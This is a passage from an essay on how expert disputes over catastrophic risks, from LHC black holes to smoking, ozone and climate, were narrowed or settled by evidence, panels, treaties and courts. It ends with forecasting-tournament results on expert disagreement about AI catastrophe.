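Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never do. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, proposed a third kind, which would radiate weakly at first and more strongly as it grew. In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within milliseconds. Its radiation keeps it from growing further but releases as much energy every second as a 12-megaton bomb. The same object inside a white dwarf would add too little heat for astronomers to notice, so the survival of white dwarfs could not rule it out.

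Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, found that Plaga had calculated the black hole's radiated power inconsistently. He used a formula that assumes the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and its size, but applied it where extra dimensions change that relation. For a black hole of the size he described, the standard formula gives about a tenth of a microwatt, lower than his figure by a factor of 10²³. Plaga's scenario assumed weaker radiation than normal, so the power could not exceed this value.

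Plaga did not concede, but Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, whose model he had borrowed, also disagreed with him. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009) worked out how the mass of a black hole from the LHC would change over time. Depending on its starting speed, the black hole would either shrink from the outset or grow briefly and then evaporate.

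Plaga also pointed to a smaller gap. Giddings and Mangano had studied black holes at least three times heavier than the mass at which quantum gravity takes over, because nobody can calculate reliably below that. Lighter ones might pass through a white dwarf. Their reply does not discuss this. The gap matters only if the first three conditions on the list also hold, but it does limit what the white dwarf evidence can prove.

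### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general difficulty. When a report calculates the chance of a disaster, the figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

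Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. For that reader, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a smaller calculated risk would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but no one can be that sure of an argument.

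A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in top journals. The exploding-stars calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance overall. Bomb designers made a comparable mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

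The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues showed that even someone who was 99.99% sure of the LHC safety argument and willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths would need to put this chance below 0.15% to accept running the collider. They saw no good case for an estimate that low, and concluded that CERN's review should not be the final word.

Here they were probably too pessimistic, because most mistakes about white dwarfs would leave the other obstacles in place. Suppose a doubter gives a 1% chance that the LHC can make black holes, a 0.1% chance that they would then be stable, and a 10% chance that stable ones would lose their charge. Multiplied together, these give a chance of one in a million. If the white-dwarf argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the risk is at most one in a billion. That is still 6.5 expected deaths,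 which Kent would not call negligible. But the three percentages are guesses, and most physicists would put the chance of stability far lower.

Ord and colleagues praised the Giddings and Mangano paper for this layering of arguments. But Kent had warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety were not fully independent, because they shared some assumptions.

### What years of operation added

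RHIC started in 2000, and its measurements soon strengthened the case that colliders would not make strangelets. Ellis and colleagues reported that the numbers of different particles produced in its collisions matched a simple model based on temperature and on the density of protons and neutrons. The same model implies that the LHC should be even less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet.

The LHC shut down for an upgrade in June 2026, after nearly 18 years. The Earth's survival adds very little evidence that the collider is safe, just as ten years without a reactor accident would reveal little about a very small risk of one. A slowly growing black hole might also take thousands of years to have any noticeable effect. No LHC experiment has reported a microscopic black hole, which is more informative because it makes the first condition on the list less likely.

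The upgraded LHC should start in 2030 with up to ten times the luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it can produce, according to Boyle (2026), in *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade*. Ten times as many collisions would still be far fewer than cosmic rays have already produced. But cosmic rays become rarer as their energy increases, so nature has produced fewer collisions like those of a much more energetic collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, therefore re-examined the astronomical evidence for a proposed collider about seven times as energetic as the LHC, and could rule out stable black holes that carry an electric charge.

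## Which kinds of evidence ended disputes, and is the pattern general?

Physicists learned much of what they needed to know about colliders from collisions that had already happened in nature. Specialists in the other five disputes mostly had to use other kinds of evidence. The table compares how each kind affected specialists' opinions.

| Form of evidence | Where it moved specialists | Where it did not settle the question |
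|---|---|---|
| Direct observation of harm | Smoking; the ozone hole; whether humans are warming the climate | The size of climate sensitivity |
| Several independent lines that agree | Smoking; the cause of the ozone hole; climate sensitivity in 2020 | Nuclear winter, where many studies share the same smoke estimates |
| A natural analogue | Colliders; very high values of climate sensitivity | Nuclear winter |
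| Staged experiments under containment | Recombinant DNA, for the particular fears tested | Smoking, where animals that breathed smoke did not get lung cancer |
| Better models alone | Ozone forecasts before 1985, probably away from the truth | Climate sensitivity before 2020; nuclear winter |

Observed harm did the most to convince specialists that a danger was real. It was most persuasive when it followed a pattern that rival explanations could not easily account for, such as death rates that rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. The warming observed so far has not settled how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, because it fits a wide range of values. Such evidence also comes late, because the harm has to begin first.

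Independent lines of evidence helped end disputes because sceptics had to explain each one away separately. The number of studies matters much less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

An analogue can put an upper limit on a risk only if it is at least as dangerous as the feared event. White dwarfs met this condition for most of the black holes that worried people. Kuwait's scattered oil fires did not, so the fact that they didn't cool the world puts no upper limit on the risk of nuclear winter.

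Staged experiments gave clear answers to narrow questions. The mouse tests of recombinant DNA, for example, covered one virus. Clear results in animals also may not apply to people. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the United States decided in 1977 to require warning labels on saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Most scientists now think the mechanism behind those cancers is not relevant to people.

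### Can models settle anything?

Models do sometimes settle questions, despite the last row of the table. The best example is the 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity, whose central range was half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. No single new observation explains the narrowing.

The team needed models to do this. Researchers cannot estimate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide from the temperature of the last ice age until they calculate how much of the cooling came from ice, dust and greenhouse gases.

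But models alone would have given a wider range, because results from the newest generation varied more than those from the previous one. Observations ruled out much of that spread, though the improvement looked smaller after the team's robustness tests.

Models can help settle a question when measurements can reveal what the models have left out. Flights into the ozone hole provided such measurements, whereas ozone forecasters in the early 1980s had relied on data from places where the reactions missing from their models had little effect.

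Colliders are a partial exception, because the physicists' confidence came largely from theory. But those theories had passed many tests in other settings, whereas nobody has shown that the Los Alamos fire model can reproduce a known firestorm.

### Are the six cases typical?

Six disputes are a small sample, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic. A scare that faded within a few months may leave no history to study. Researchers have compiled larger collections of warnings, but none was designed to show which kinds of evidence end disputes.

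Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), takes the hopeful view that scientists, given time, reach a consensus on a wide range of alleged hazards. He used cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Lawless's team had listed more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and Lawless picked 45 for detailed study. He meant them to be representative but did not closely follow any fixed criteria.

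Mazur judged 31 of these cases, from 1948 to 1971, with about thirty years of hindsight. Resources' review, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

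These clues would not have sorted the six disputes well. Scientists at respected institutions raised the alarm about both CFCs and recombinant DNA, but ordinary recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be safe. The clues would also have wrongly counted against Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, because she was writing as a journalist and citizen.

Mazur's 58% is also a poor estimate of how often warnings prove true. Even if his cases were a random sample, with only 31 of them the real share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 75%. They were not random, because a warning had to reach the popular press to get onto Lawless's list. The cases also exclude workplace hazards, and so leave out many of the people who are exposed to a new substance first and in the largest doses.

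Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless activity. They found 88. They counted a case as a real false positive only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used) that the risk was absent. The chapter by Hansen and Tickner lists their verdicts.

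| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss, global warming |
| Still undecided | 32 | Cyclamate, mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, Southern corn leaf blight |

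Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". The 88 cases cannot show that, because they are a sample of complaints about regulation, not of regulations or warnings. Most came from four authors or pairs of authors. An unnecessary rule that none of these critics complained about would probably be missing. The rules on recombinant DNA research are not on the list, though they might well have qualified. The vaccine scare was scientifically a false alarm, but the definition also excludes it because no government acted on it.

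A more serious objection comes from Cox (2007), who argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the 2007 study called many highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. These criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which would help explain why the study found so few false positives.

The verdicts depend on how strict the criteria are. In 1959, reports that a weedkiller used on cranberries caused cancer frightened Americans. Resources calls this a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. They admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. Even without their criteria, it is clear that some critics dismissed real dangers, since the 88 cases include ozone loss and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

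The third collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), consists almost entirely of disasters. Its 14 case studies cover well-known hazards, all of them "false negatives" that governments treated as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. In the case of asbestos, a British factory inspector described the harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type a hundred years later.

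The editors knew that this was one-sided and asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. The representatives pointed to a book with about 25, but after a closer look they declined to put forward even its strongest half dozen. Most contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs. A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 cases, according to IISD (2013), a think tank. It was less one-sided, since it included Hansen and Tickner's chapter and technologies whose risks were still uncertain. But the editors and their advisers again chose the topics. The two volumes are good evidence that long delays happen, but they cannot show how often.

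The three collections also overlap. Mazur's book is one of the main sources of the 88 alleged false alarms, and the book that industry recommended to the agency is another. The collections therefore don't provide three independent estimates of how often warnings are right, and nobody has a good estimate.

The 88 cases in the 2013 chapter suggest that famous disputes are unusually likely to have ended. More than a third of the 88 were undecided, including cyclamate, which the United States had banned more than forty years earlier. Many of the undecided cases concern small effects from low doses of a chemical, the sort of question Weinberg thought was usually too expensive to answer. It is especially hard to establish that a substance is safe. At the time of the chapter, IARC had put only one substance in its category for agents that probably do not cause cancer in people.

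The larger samples also include a kind of ending that none of the six disputes had, in which the forecast date passed without the predicted event. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly one of 1918, and one of them died. Experts expected an epidemic the following winter, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had only minor symptoms, but the programme went ahead and reached about 40 million people. Officials suspended it in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disease. By spring there had been no epidemic, and it was clear that the forecast was wrong. Forecasts of eventual ozone loss, or of warming after the oceans catch up, can't be settled this way because they don't specify a date.

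### Does more research prolong the argument?

Some scholars think that research often makes a controversy worse. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that nature is complicated enough for each discipline to find real facts about a different part of it, and that each set of facts tends to suit people with particular values. More research then gives every side more facts to choose from. He cites earlier works, including a 1986 book by David Collingridge and Colin Reeve, that argued that facts cannot overcome conflicts of values and interests and may reinforce them.

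In the dispute over genetically modified crops, each side can point to a real flaw in the other's studies. According to *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, experts who favour the crops cite surveys of farmers, which describe real conditions but often have weak methods. Experts who oppose them cite controlled experiments, which are rigorous but may not show what happens on an ordinary farm. The author, a philosopher who served on the board of a food co-operative during one such dispute, thinks people were really arguing about whether to treat food mainly as a commodity, a question that better safety tests would not answer.

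Brian Martin, who has studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water, writes in The Conversation that new evidence seldom makes much difference to such controversies. One reason is that the sides disagree about who has to prove what. Supporters of fluoridation want convincing evidence of harm before they change their minds, while opponents want proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt. Nearly all studies leave some doubt, so both sides can keep their positions.

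Even randomised experiments, the kind Fisher wanted for smoking, do not persuade everyone. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. A handbook chapter by Martin and a co-author describes how the Mayo Clinic tested this claim in two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Pauling kept promoting the treatment, and the dispute lasted more than twenty years.

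Sarewitz uses the American presidential election of 2000 to show why technical work may not end a political dispute. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million, while more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or too many. An unofficial newspaper recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for judging those ballots. The courts took 36 days to settle the matter, and most people accepted the result. Sarewitz imagines giving the problem to statisticians, engineers and psychologists instead, and expects they would still have been arguing long after the courts had finished.

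The example is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in his title. The experts would have failed in Florida because the margin was far smaller than the uncertainty in the count. With a margin of half a million votes, no reasonable rule about the uncounted ballots could have changed the winner. The tenfold difference in lung cancer between smokers and non-smokers was also large compared with the uncertainty.

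It is also hard to show that research causes controversies to last. High stakes attract both research money and determined opponents, so long disputes would have produced many studies even if those studies had shortened them. Sociologists may also get a gloomy impression because they have more reason to study disputes that last decades than ones that end quickly. And the dispute over nuclear winter has lasted forty years with rather little research.

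Public argument may continue after specialists have agreed. In *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), *Slate* complained that the political controversy over global warming was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-funded research. During those years, specialists had largely stopped arguing about whether humans were contributing to the warming. *Scientific consensus on climate change* (Takle, 2004) summarises a survey by the historian Naomi Oreskes of 928 abstracts published from 1993 to 2003. None disagreed with the view that humans had caused at least part of the warming. The count slightly overstates the consensus, because abstracts that took no position could not disagree, but if many researchers had doubted the view, some of their papers should have appeared in the survey.

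Surveys show similar gaps on other subjects. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of the scientists it asked thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public. The scientists belonged to a general scientific society and not all of them were specialists, so the survey does not show what the relevant experts thought.

Martin and his co-author warn against dividing a controversy too neatly into a scientific part and a social part. Analysts who do so tend to accept the orthodox view and look for social causes only among its critics, although interests and professional pressure can shape orthodox views too. The warning is fair, and money and convenience did affect several of the six disputes. But social pressure does not easily explain why specialists accepted chlorine as the cause of the ozone hole. Meteorologists and chemists had made rival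 predictions about the gases in the hole, and the aircraft measurements could have contradicted the chemists' prediction.

Specialists can also disagree because their values lead them to demand different standards of proof. In the 2000s two critics attacked the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures, reconstructed largely from tree rings, in which recent warming looks exceptional. Issues in Science and Technology notes that one of them, Steven McIntyre, said he was mainly concerned with avoiding false positives, which here means accepting a reconstruction that was wrong. The climate scientists who replied also wanted to avoid rejecting one that was right. People who fear costly climate policies have reason to worry more about wrongly accepting a reconstruction, while people who fear the warming have reason to worry more about wrongly rejecting one. Two experts could therefore agree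 on what the tree rings show and still disagree about whether to accept the graph. Stronger data would still help, because they would make both mistakes less likely.

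## What did expert panels, treaties and courts add to the evidence?

In several of the six disputes, official panels, treaty negotiators and judges had to decide what to do while experts disagreed about how much proof was enough. They produced very little new data. The panels mostly told outsiders what specialists already believed, and the ozone treaty let governments act while specialists were still arguing. The main exception was the lawsuits against tobacco companies, which uncovered evidence the companies had withheld.

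### A committee the tobacco industry could accept

In June 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking, but little happened for almost a year. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history by two members of the eventual committee and one of its staff, gives a newspaper reporter much of the credit for getting the committee formed. In May 1962 the reporter asked Kennedy at a press conference whether smoking caused disease. Kennedy joked that the stock market was in enough trouble already and promised a fuller answer later. Two weeks afterwards Surgeon General Luther Terry announced that he would form a committee.

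Terry asked health charities, the American Medical Association, federal agencies and the tobacco industry to suggest members. Together they listed 155 names, and each group could veto any name for any reason. Peter Hamill, the official who then chose the members, said that the tobacco representatives vetoed no one. He wanted at least one member proposed by the industry's research committee, and picked two.

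Nobody who had taken a public position on smoking could serve on the panel. Donald Shopland, who joined the staff as a teenager, told the Cancer History Project that this rule excluded almost everyone who had done research on the subject. Many of the ten members smoked. In the oral history *Interview I* (1990), Guthrie, the doctor who replaced Hamill halfway through, describes three of them as practically chain-smokers.

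This neutrality had drawbacks. The members were unfamiliar with the roughly 7,000 studies before them, and spent two meetings working out how to begin. The surgeon in charge of the cancer chapter emphasized genes so heavily that, in Shopland's view, the chapter was in disarray by late summer 1963. Leonard Schuman, the committee's epidemiologist, took 30 days off from his university to rework it.

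The committee also had to explain how it would identify a "cause" without a randomised experiment. Among other things, it asked whether an association was strong, whether different studies found it, whether the exposure came before the disease, and whether the result fit with what else doctors knew. Epidemiologists still use versions of these tests, which may be the committee's most lasting contribution to science.

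Guthrie says a conclusion went into the report only if all ten members agreed, so they reworded each one until everyone did. That made the report hard to attack but cautious. It called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, partly because the member who studied habit-forming drugs used the World Health Organization's definition of addiction at the time.

The selection does seem to have earned trust. In an article reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, *Life* magazine told readers that others had said all this before, but that it now came with "greater authority" from men the industry had approved. In a 1960 poll, about six in ten American doctors thought smoking definitely or probably caused lung cancer. By 1965, more than nine in ten associated the two. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the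 share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

Those surveys cannot separate the report's influence from that of other news about smoking over the same years. Cigarette sales, a more direct sign, fell by 15% in the three months after the report came out, but by only 5% over the whole year. Most specialists had already agreed by the late 1950s, but the committee reached ordinary doctors and smokers who had not yet accepted the specialists' answer.

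### Panels made up of specialists

The US National Academies appoint experts to their committees and try to control bias. Members are unpaid and must disclose financial interests. Staff look for a balance of opinions, and outside reviewers criticise the draft. Since 1997 American law has also required the Academies to publish the names of proposed members so that the public can object. Charney's group in 1979 relied on simulations by Manabe's and Hansen's teams, but it avoided an obvious conflict of interest because neither man was among its nine members.

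The IPCC involves governments directly. They nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The authors must respond to every review comment, and the 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until none of them objects, while the authors make sure the wording still matches the chapters. A government that has approved every sentence cannot easily disown the report later. But the process is slow, and the need for unanimity favours cautious wording, as it did with the smoking committee.

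The laboratories that ran colliders had people much closer to the experiments assess the risks. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson says that the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review were CERN employees. They relied on white dwarf calculations by Mangano, who worked at CERN, and Giddings, who was due to visit. Johnson writes that there would be an enormous scandal if a drug company assessed its own product this way.

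He overstates the case against Brookhaven's review when he says that three of its four authors were experimental physicists who planned to work on RHIC. Two of the four, Jaffe and Wilczek, were theorists. CERN also had its review checked by a committee of scientists from outside the laboratory, but most of them were physicists with their own reasons to want the collider.

Johnson argues that physicists may accept a larger risk for the sake of a discovery than other people would. Defenders of the laboratories sometimes ask why physicists would endanger their own children, but Johnson replies that nobody accuses them of wanting a disaster. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested appointing two teams, one to assess the danger as objectively as possible and a "red team" to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

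CERN appointed no red team, but Plaga in effect acted as one. Both sides published their calculations, so other physicists could check them. Conflicts of interest matter less for calculations like these than for judgements that nobody can check, such as whether a remaining risk is small enough to ignore.

### Acting before and after specialists agreed

| Action | Date | What specialists thought at the time |
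|---|---|---|
| US law requiring warnings on cigarette packets | 1965 | They had agreed since the late 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer |
| US rules on recombinant DNA | 1976 | They were divided and had little evidence |
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans | 1978 | Chlorine would destroy ozone, but estimates of how much kept changing |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | They were still testing what caused the ozone hole |
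| First United Nations climate treaty | 1992 | The IPCC had not yet said that human influence was discernible |

The timing of action depended at least as much on its cost as on the state of the science. When the United States banned CFCs in spray cans, the Academy's latest estimate of the eventual ozone loss was only about 7%. But manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and many shoppers had already stopped buying the sprays. The government did not ban CFCs in refrigerators, because no substitute was readily available.

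Cigarettes had no substitute either, and nearly half of American adults smoked them. A week after the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would require warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress intervened with a weaker law the next year. According to a memo quoted by LeMaistre and colleagues, a Philip Morris executive had privately advised the industry to seek a mild federal label to forestall action by the states. Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television and radio until the start of the 1970s.

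*Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses a dilemma named after David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people know too little about its dangers to control it well, and by the time they know enough, businesses and customers depend on it and resist controls. Cigarettes fit this description more closely than spray cans, which were in wide use by 1974 even though Americans gave up the CFCs in them quite easily. The article also finds that societies have managed risks from research itself more easily than many risks from finished products. Recombinant DNA is an example, because the biologists who agreed to a moratorium before Asilomar had no customers.

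### A treaty that could tighten

The Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987, while NASA's aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole from Chile. The negotiators had relied on forecasts of worldwide ozone loss and deliberately left the hole aside, because nobody had yet shown what caused it.

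Halving CFCs would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. But Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol required members to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, after expert panels had reported on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs. A two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption could then make every member cut a listed chemical faster, without parliaments having to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical still required ratification.

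The members used this procedure almost at once. In 1990 they agreed that richer countries would stop making CFCs by 2000, with a few exceptions, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. A government that doubted the forecasts in 1987 only had to accept the first step. NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA had no such procedure.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, changed its position twice. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Around 1981, when new rules looked unlikely, it cut back its search for substitutes. In September 1986 DuPont and the main industry group endorsed international limits.

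American CFC producers came to support a treaty before scientists had explained the ozone hole, so new evidence was only part of the reason. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to make it regulate CFCs. The producers had already lost most of the spray-can market at home while their European rivals kept theirs, and they feared more rules that would apply only to them. A treaty would restrict their rivals too. It would also create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell.

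Evidence probably mattered more the second time. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined by about 2–3% over the latitudes of the United States and Europe since 1969. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The treaty had already made the business less attractive, but for six months DuPont had not decided to leave it.

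### What lawsuits uncovered

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and won almost nothing for forty years. In the 1990s state governments sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Minnesota's lawyers obtained about 35 million pages of documents. A 1998 settlement with 46 states required the companies to put many of their papers online. The state attorneys general also forced the industry to close its research council, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society.

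In July 1963, while the Surgeon General's committee was still at work, the chief lawyer at Brown and Williamson wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The document later leaked from a law firm that was preparing a company's defence. LeMaistre and colleagues quote a later Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, who wondered how different the 1964 report would have been if the companies had shared their research. That research would probably have changed what the committee wrote about addiction, but it could hardly have changed much on lung cancer in men, where the committee already found the evidence sufficient.

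In 1999 the US government sued the major tobacco companies under a racketeering law written for organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. By then nobody serious doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, so she did not have to resolve a scientific dispute. Her main question was what the companies had known and what they had told their customers, which is the kind of question courts are good at answering. An appeals court had ruled out making the companies give up their past profits, so her main remedy was to order them to publish corrections, the first of which did not appear until 2017.

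Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked judges to decide whether the machine was safe, but hardly any court ruled on that question. Swiss judges dismissed one case because a treaty makes CERN immune from lawsuits. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the US government had helped to pay for the collider and therefore owed the public an environmental impact statement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their suit for lack of jurisdiction in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), though Judge Helen Gillmor remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) because a speculative fear of future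 harm did not entitle him to sue.

Germany's constitutional court came closest to addressing the physics. It rejected a woman's complaint about the collider because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). According to SBS's *Woman fails to halt atom smasher*, the court added that "overwhelming scientific opinion" saw no danger. The judges therefore relied on physicists, whose impartiality the collider's opponents doubted.

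Johnson believes that courts could do better, and he found a precedent from 1946. A Kentucky railway wanted to stop a coal mine from removing its underground pillars, which might have sent a landslide onto a passing train. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge thought a fatal accident too improbable, but the appeals court disagreed, holding that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

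Applied literally, that rule would forbid any experiment that nobody could prove to be risk-free. Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine how a safety assessment was produced. They could ask whether its authors had something to gain, whether the underlying theory was likely to change, and whether colleagues felt free to disagree. His later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, argues that courts can and must judge such risks by qualitative reasoning. A judge could learn from these questions that an assessment needed an independent check, but not whether the white dwarf calculation was correct.

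### A court for science

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted a court that could judge the calculations themselves. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he proposed it in 1967 because he distrusted advisory committees, whose members often had their minds made up and did not have to answer to the public. Scientists on each side would argue their case and cross-examine their opponents. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who would publish a ruling on the facts and leave the policy to politicians.

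The idea of a science court was briefly very popular. President Ford's administration set up a task force on it, about 250 people attended a meeting on it in September 1976, and 28 leaders of scientific organisations endorsed a trial. Critics replied that choosing which facts to examine is itself a political decision, and that anyone who knows enough to judge a dispute already has an opinion about it. They also feared that an official verdict would discourage further research and dissent. Ford lost the election, and the Carter administration had other priorities. Minnesota's governor suggested using the procedure in a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part.

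Kantrowitz blamed politicians and scientists in Washington, who he thought did not want an institution they could not control. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, gives a more specific explanation, based on small trials that he and Kantrowitz ran at universities. Each time, only the side that was losing the political fight wanted a hearing. A court that depends on both sides' consent will therefore have few cases.

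In one test, Mazur asked two scientists who thought power lines endangered health to list their factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote the list, and the opponents generally found the new version much better. Both sides had testified at the same official hearings but had never compared their claims directly.

Mazur found that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, although critics had predicted otherwise. When opponents compared their claims, they found that they disagreed about much less than they had thought. The existing data could never resolve the few disagreements that remained, so judges ruling on them would have been guessing. He concluded that the court needed a referee instead of judges, to help the two sides write down what they agreed on and what they did not.

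## Has evidence so far narrowed expert disagreement about AI catastrophe?

In the dispute over AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, has acted somewhat like Mazur's referee. Since 2022 it has questioned AI specialists and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The two groups have recently moved closer on how much AI will change the world, but there is no good evidence yet that they have moved closer on whether it will cause a catastrophe.

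### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer.

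*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all dangers combined. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. On AI alone, the gap was wider:

| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

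Months of debate hardly moved either group. Individuals also differed much more than the group medians did. Excluding the few answers of exactly zero, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million or less at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

How the organisers found their experts may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI.

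### Eight weeks of looking for a decisive question

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that people who disagree design together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Both groups forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

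Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall was partly due to events outside the study. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

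Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics tended to reason from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

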